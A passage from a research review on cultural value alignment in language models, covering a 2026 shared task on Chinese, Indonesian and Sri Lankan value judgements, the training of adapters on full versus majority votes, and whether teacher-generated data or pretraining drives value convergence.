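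In the PlurVA-LLM 2026 shared task, research teams competed to build one system that makes value judgements for China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. For their entry, described in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026) trained a single adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on all three countries' questions, with prompts that indicated the country and the value concerned. The adapted model answered 78.5 percent of the Chinese questions correctly, 71.5 percent of the Indonesian ones and 91.6 percent of the Sri Lankan ones.

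Their Indonesian data has five citizens' votes on each question. Training on only the majority's answer gave 65.1 percent accuracy, while training on all five votes as separate examples gave 68.9 percent. When a question splits three to two, the second method teaches the model both answers in roughly those proportions. Keeping every American vote on the elderly mother would likewise preserve the 20 percent who chose answer B.

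On the questions for Sri Lanka, the country with the least data, the shared adapter scored 87.3 percent and a separate one scored 83.4. Adding 85 school exam questions on civics and health, which the two researchers adapted themselves as native Sinhala speakers, raised the score to 89.0. This gain suggests that general knowledge and familiarity with the format also improve scores on this test of values.

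The task can't show whether the model keeps the three value systems separate, because each country has its own questions. A direct test would ask the model the elderly-mother question as a Chinese, an Indonesian and a Sri Lankan user, then compare its answers with local votes. Scoring by accuracy also rewards choosing an accepted answer, so a system could score well without ever giving the minority's view.

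### Synthetic data or pretraining?

Alignment data can change a model's values. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models through the stages of training and found that SFT data sets values that mostly persist. Widely used preference datasets barely changed these values, because the better and worse answers in them express similar values. Synthetic pairs with a deliberately wide gap in values could override the values set by SFT. This fits the Meta result that training on near-identical candidates teaches a model little about values.

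That makes a teacher model's answers a plausible source of convergence, since many projects use them for SFT. But other work points to pretraining. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the similarity of models' outputs to base models, which have had no alignment training, but it also cites evidence that students inherit and amplify a teacher's lack of diversity. Zeng and colleagues say that models asked to expand cultural seeds often drift back to Western perspectives, and they attribute this to pretraining. They offer this as a reason for their method, not as a measured result.

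No study here separates the two causes. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five post-training methods and repeats each with two more random seeds. It doesn't score the base models first, so it can show that the methods lead to different values, but not how far the final values were already present in the base models. The Meta survey compares finished models, whose developers mostly don't disclose which teacher models they used.

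A cleaner experiment would take two base models, for example one pretrained mostly on English and one mostly on Indonesian, and fine-tune two copies of each, one per teacher, on two teachers' answers to the same questions. Researchers would score the base models and all four students in both languages against local survey answers. If students of the same teacher ended up alike regardless of pretraining, synthetic data would be the stronger cause. If students with the same base model ended up alike regardless of teacher, changing the teacher would have little effect, and a developer would need different pretraining text. Two more students, trained on answers by local people, would show how much of the convergence human-written data could prevent.
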